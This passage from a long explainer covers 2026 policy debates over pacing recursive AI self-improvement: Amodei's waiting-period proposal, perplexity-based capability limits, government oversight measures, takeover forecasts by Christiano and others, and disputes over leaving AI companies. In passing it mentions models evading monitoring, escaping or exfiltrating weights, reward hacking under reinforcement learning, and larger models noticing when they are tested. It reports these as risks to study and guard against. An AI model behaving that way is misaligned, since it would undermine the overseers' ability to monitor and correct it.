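The first step makes the others more credible because evaluators inside a company could see whether it was breaking an agreement. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI soon followed. The second step needs government help partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

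Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. This would protect the American lead, which he wants to use for safety work. But it could make the third step harder, since China has little reason to cooperate with a plan meant to keep it behind.

In a second essay on November 30, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law. The law would require:

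- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside companies
- a speed limit to prevent full RSI
- safety conditions for more capable models

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that government testers or licensed third parties could block a model's training as well as its release. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

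He still opposes a full pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that every country joined. If he wouldn't, the race with China is not his main reason for opposing one.

### How much a waiting period would slow the loop

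Amodei's proposed speed limit would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The wait would do little to slow today's research but would slow progress more as the self-improvement loop got faster.

Suppose a company takes 90 days to develop each new model. A 90-day wait would halve its speed if it did no capability research in the meantime. If AI had shortened the cycle to nine days, the same wait would make each cycle 11 times as long. In practice, people and older models could continue the research, so the slowdown would be smaller. Companies might also release many slightly better models so that none counted as "significantly" more capable.

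The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build its successor. It would also set a minimum time between generations, though according to Ord's analysis, progress could still become extremely fast.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which exempts safety and security research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. With a 90-day cycle, a 14-day wait would slow development by at most 13 percent.

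Häggström points out that this would delay things only slightly. If there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI systems, and no progress happens during the waits, six waits of 14 days would delay that moment by 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now says Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85, when he should stop the car.

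Over the same six generations, the wait Amodei wants required by law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that his competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

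The payoff tables suggest when he is right. Stopping alone makes sense if it reduces the total risk enough or persuades others to stop. It makes less sense if a rival would soon build an equally dangerous system. Even then, Anthropic could probably wait longer than 14 days, since it has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without dropping out of the race.

Outsiders can't easily check these promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for that training run, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule would be more credible if an evaluator inside the company confirmed them publicly. But according to thezvi, companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

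### Limits on capability

A waiting period limits how soon a model can help with research, but not how capable it can be. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's on the same day that Amodei published his second essay. They think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

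They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had made a similar proposal on November 22. The Free Press Journal reports that he wants companies to stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading models' written reasoning. He expects new capabilities to appear when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. At the rate METR's researchers calculated for 2026, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.7 in less than five months.

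Limits based on perplexity have an advantage over limits based on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to build better models with less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses that number as the threshold for a frontier model.

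But Kaplan doesn't think perplexity is enough either, because it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language report on his reply. Lower log-perplexity is better, as is a higher score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
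| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies would find ways to game the measure. A limit on pretraining could push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks may teach models to pursue high scores by any means. Anthropic's larger models do somewhat better on its automated tests for misalignment, but this is hard to interpret because larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested.

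In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit by comparing models that anyone can download. He found that models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best of these models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller if the limit led companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

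Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI speeds up research. This seems better than relying on perplexity alone. A company could still dispute any of these results, so someone would need authority to decide when it had reached a limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

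### What governments would need to know

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' own use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies supervise the systems involved. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, since a model can speed up research long before its release.

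Their second priority is to develop ways of slowing an intelligence explosion. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or require better monitoring before a company automates more of its research. They could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. Some of the most capable systems might have to run on isolated networks so they couldn't escape or send out their own weights.

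The paper also recommends international agreements and research on how to verify them. Countries could begin by sharing reports of incidents and warning signs. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a step in this direction, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare in case they fail to stop an intelligence explosion. Governments could write emergency plans, improve defences against biological attacks and make sure that their own AI systems obey the law. These measures would be useful even if the race argument were right, because they don't require any rival to slow down.

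The paper doesn't recommend a particular speed limit, and it warns that governments could abuse the power to impose one. For example, a government might slow every company except its favourite. The limit would then concentrate power, which is one of the dangers that slowing down is supposed to reduce.

### Resistance to speed limits

Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September essay, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Huang has a commercial reason to object, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use and slower development could hurt its business, but this doesn't show that he is wrong. Chinese state media also opposed the essay's proposal.

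Trump called the push to pace AI development a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. But on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, including Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Huang. The accord is voluntary and calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

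Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also sets no limit on how fast AI may improve, which helps explain why Amodei and Huang could both sign it. Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that he still supports rapid AI development and was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

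Passing a law could take a long time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a full day to say hello. He therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. If AI systems take over most AI research before a law passes, those standards may be the only limits in place.

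### Who would decide

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, asks who gets to decide how fast AI develops. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would agree on shared standards, though Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Amodei would let public agencies and licensed testers block a model. Under either plan, people outside the United States would have little say over a technology that could disempower them too.

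Accelerationists object that a regulator could itself be dangerous. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

Applying the rules only to companies at the frontier would spare small firms most of the cost, but it wouldn't prevent the largest companies from shaping the rules in their own favour. Published criteria, courts that can overturn decisions and auditors whom the companies don't choose would help prevent this. The accelerationist alternative also lets a few people decide how fast development goes, since the heads of the leading companies set the pace when there are no limits.

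The writer Venkatesh Rao argues that even accelerationists should want pacing. One possible reason is that a serious accident could lead to much harsher restrictions. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but it hardened American opposition to nuclear power for decades. Rising costs were already discouraging new reactors by then. Public opinion could turn against AI in a similar way. *ModelTalk* describes how anger about data centres and fear of misaligned agents combined in 2026 to create strong pressure for regulation.

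This reason will not persuade someone who thinks a serious accident is very unlikely. But an accelerationist who wants AI to cure diseases has to consider how many years an accident could set progress back. If there were a 20 percent chance of an accident that led to a ten-year ban, the expected delay would be two years. A six-month slowdown that halved this chance would reduce the expected delay by a year, twice the length of the slowdown. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman giving a simpler reason for accepting limits: "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

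## How researchers and the AI safety community divide

About half of the machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least as likely as not. Nobody seems to have repeated the question on that scale since AI began to speed up AI research. It is also unclear how many researchers share each of the reasons for wanting rapid progress, such as successionism or the belief that nobody can stop the race.

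### What surveys have found

The research project AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, defined an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53 percent of respondents thought this at least 50 percent likely. The definition includes no starting date, so someone who expected the explosion in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2080 could give the same answer.

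The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent still thinks humanity will probably keep control, so the survey doesn't show that most researchers expect a disaster. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher now, which is plausible, but he has no newer data.

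There is even less evidence about what the public thinks of recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported in October 2025 that three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, similar to the rules for medicines. People can want such regulation without having a view on self-improving AI.

### Company researchers and academics

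Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with systems that could, and what governments should do about the risks.

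Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger from AI arrive faster. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. So at least 11 participants had such doubts and still considered automated research one of the worst risks.

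The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could produce ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. This makes the doubt about the models' ability look less important, but the difficulty of identifying transformative ideas in advance still applies to AI research, where there is no equivalent of checking a proof.

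Participants offered several explanations for the divide. People at the companies had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. One participant said that raising the subject in universities could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the companies need to impress investors. So company researchers probably have better information than academics, but they are also more likely to have started out convinced.

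Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that, once crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to prevent. Almost all participants favoured more transparency. Twenty gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half of these expected companies to keep the models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

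These counts are a poor guide to the whole field. The researchers invited 182 people, and only 14 percent took part. Ten participants came through professional contacts or recommendations, and people who agree to an hour-long interview on this subject probably take it more seriously than their colleagues. The interviews took place more than a year before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

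### Forecasts after METR's study

METR's report made several well-known forecasters expect superintelligence much sooner. Paul Christiano, who had once argued for a slow takeoff against Yudkowsky, gave three public lectures in Toronto that month. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he spoke only for himself. In the first lecture, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying 6 to 18 months in the second.

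The AI Futures Project, which produced the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also revised its forecast. Its member Eli Lifland, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The table separates what each forecaster expects from what each wants people to do. Christiano's figures come from an interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

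| | Prediction | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The risk of losing control in that year is nearer 10 percent than 1 percent | Pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready |
| AI Futures Project | AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. There is a 35 to 65 percent chance that it can do all white-collar work before 2028 | An industry-wide pause, then an international agreement |
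| Mowshowitz | The chance that AI can take over AI research in 2027 is somewhat below 50 percent. Losing control that year is possible but unlikely | Gain more time, and make plans that also work if superintelligence comes later |
| Naam | AI will remain far less capable at real research than popular forecasts imply | Base forecasts on data from real work, and publish more of it |

Christiano's view of the danger has changed little. He had earlier put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at 50 percent, and he now says that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He has changed his mind about when to expect it, partly because of METR's report and AI's results in mathematics and computer science. He thinks AI achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if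 machine learning research went the same way, though he acknowledges that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute.

His figures are roughly consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and rushing to build it leads to a takeover half the time, the risk of a takeover that year is about 17 percent. He says that going at full speed without precautions would raise the risk significantly above 10 percent.

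Christiano wants to slow down early because he doubts that companies could slow down safely later. If a company stopped after building a very dangerous model, a rival state might steal the model, and the company would then be in a close race with a less careful developer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, recommends a future that he doesn't expect. Under his "Plan A," countries would limit computing power and pause AI development in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms the best human experts. If nobody had solved alignment by then, the pause could continue indefinitely. But Rodriguez and Cox report that he doesn't think people will solve these problems in time.

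Some of the disagreement comes from vague language. When Lifland worried that humanity might lose control within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon complained that some people use such phrases for extinction and others for gradual disempowerment. Christiano more precisely defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

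Mother Jones calls the fear of a government falling by May 2027 an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are a few years away. The most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle; Christiano, for example, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. When several of them change their minds because of one report, that report is the only new evidence.

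The report surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected them to be surprised, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. In *AI #194*, he writes that some people have since changed their forecasts too much.

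Sceptics can point to a Mother Jones report that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one.

Mowshowitz also expects people to call the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly. A quiet year would be only weak evidence against Christiano's forecast, which puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at 33 percent. Suppose a sceptic puts it at 2 percent. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 98 percent chance and Christiano 67 percent, so the result favours the sceptic by a factor of about 1.5. Its arrival would favour Christiano by a factor of more than 16. A quiet year would count much more heavily against someone who had been nearly certain that superintelligence would arrive.

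### Whether to work at the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

One reason to leave an AI company is that it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone. Another is that resignations put pressure on those who remain. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

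The case for staying at an AI company is strongest for people whose work makes AI safer. Losing a safety researcher may just make the company less careful, whereas losing a leading capabilities researcher may slow it down until it finds a replacement. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) also lists arguments in favor of Anthropic as a whole, such as that its commercial success gives it influence over policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 still considers the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic may end up with a lead of less than a month to use for safety work.

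Employees could also stay and organise. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander argues that a dozen top researchers who threatened to walk out would be hard to ignore, because they are almost irreplaceable. American law protects even two employees who act together over working conditions, and recursive self-improvement affects working conditions because it would automate their jobs. Agreements between unions also get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a model that was harder to monitor before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would also refuse to build one.

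This plan would have to work soon, because a strike by human researchers hurts the company less as AI systems take over more of the research.

### Alexander's critique and the replies

Alexander's late 2026 post *Against SURA* criticises the demand that people stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, which he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By his definition, SURA means that worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.

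Scott Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. His fallback is for the more careful companies to stay ahead, build dangerous AI before anyone else, and use their lead to make it safe. He thinks SURA would ruin this fallback by removing careful people and companies from the race. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz agrees that a pause may not happen and that many of the good outcomes would then depend on the fallback. He considers this Alexander's strongest point, but thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even the fallback.

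Whether SURA improves humanity's overall chance of doing well depends largely on how well the fallback would work. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 95 percent chance of doing well with a pause and a 70 percent chance with the fallback. Its overall chance is then 75 percent. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 30 percent but lowers the fallback's chance of success to 65 percent, the overall chance falls slightly, to 74 percent. But if SURA raises the chance of a pause by the same amount and lowers the fallback's chance of success from 20 to 15 percent, the overall chance rises from 35 to 39 percent.

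Alexander puts the overall risk of doom at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of the fallback would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong told him it was extremely wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of the proposal that one company stop alone. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Reed (2026) reports that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He proposes that one company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stops. The company would then lose some time but would not permanently give up the race. This could work if each developer is willing to hold back as long as the others do, but it would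 fail if rivals used the pause to get ahead.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that the fallback amounts to ordinary racing, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys try to get there first. He cites Alexander's own older principle that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical argument, to methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is the second kind, since a careless company can also decide that it is the careful one. Buterin's objection fits the history of OpenAI and Anthropic well, but it leaves open what a careful company should do if others keep racing, which is the question Alexander was trying to answer.

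### Accusations about motives

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and cynics say that AI companies talk about catastrophe to raise their share prices. Others suspect the companies of distracting people from present harms or of seeking rules that only large companies can meet. Alexander replies that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology, and that researchers with no ties to AI companies are just as worried.

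That is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell shares, but it is weak evidence on whether commercial interests affect the laws Anthropic asks for. The text of a proposal is better evidence. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had quietly promoted. To halt a model's training, the Commerce Secretary would have had to convince a federal court that the risk was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. The proposal in Amodei's November essay, by contrast, would let states pass stricter laws.

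Rival companies make accusations too. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic want humanity to surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios attributed the criticism of this view to "top AI executives", and Mowshowitz thinks it mostly came from OpenAI. Nobody has published how many Anthropic employees hold the view.

People who worry about AI face similar charges. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz describes a campaign of personal attacks on AI safety groups. He says it mainly targets effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded AI safety work. Some critics attribute the warnings to fear or self-importance, while Jan Kulveit thinks successionism helps AI developers feel better about their work.

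People worried about AI can be harsh too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and jokes that he proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that AI is so dangerous, had denied making personal attacks and asked for a response to his arguments.

Giving up money is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong. Alexander believes Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by resigning, and by November Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. His company gives him a reason to say so, but that doesn't make his arguments any worse.

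Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word. Anyone can check a calculation about diminishing returns, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. This makes it relevant that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project, though the author declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that staff in this position must withdraw from such work.
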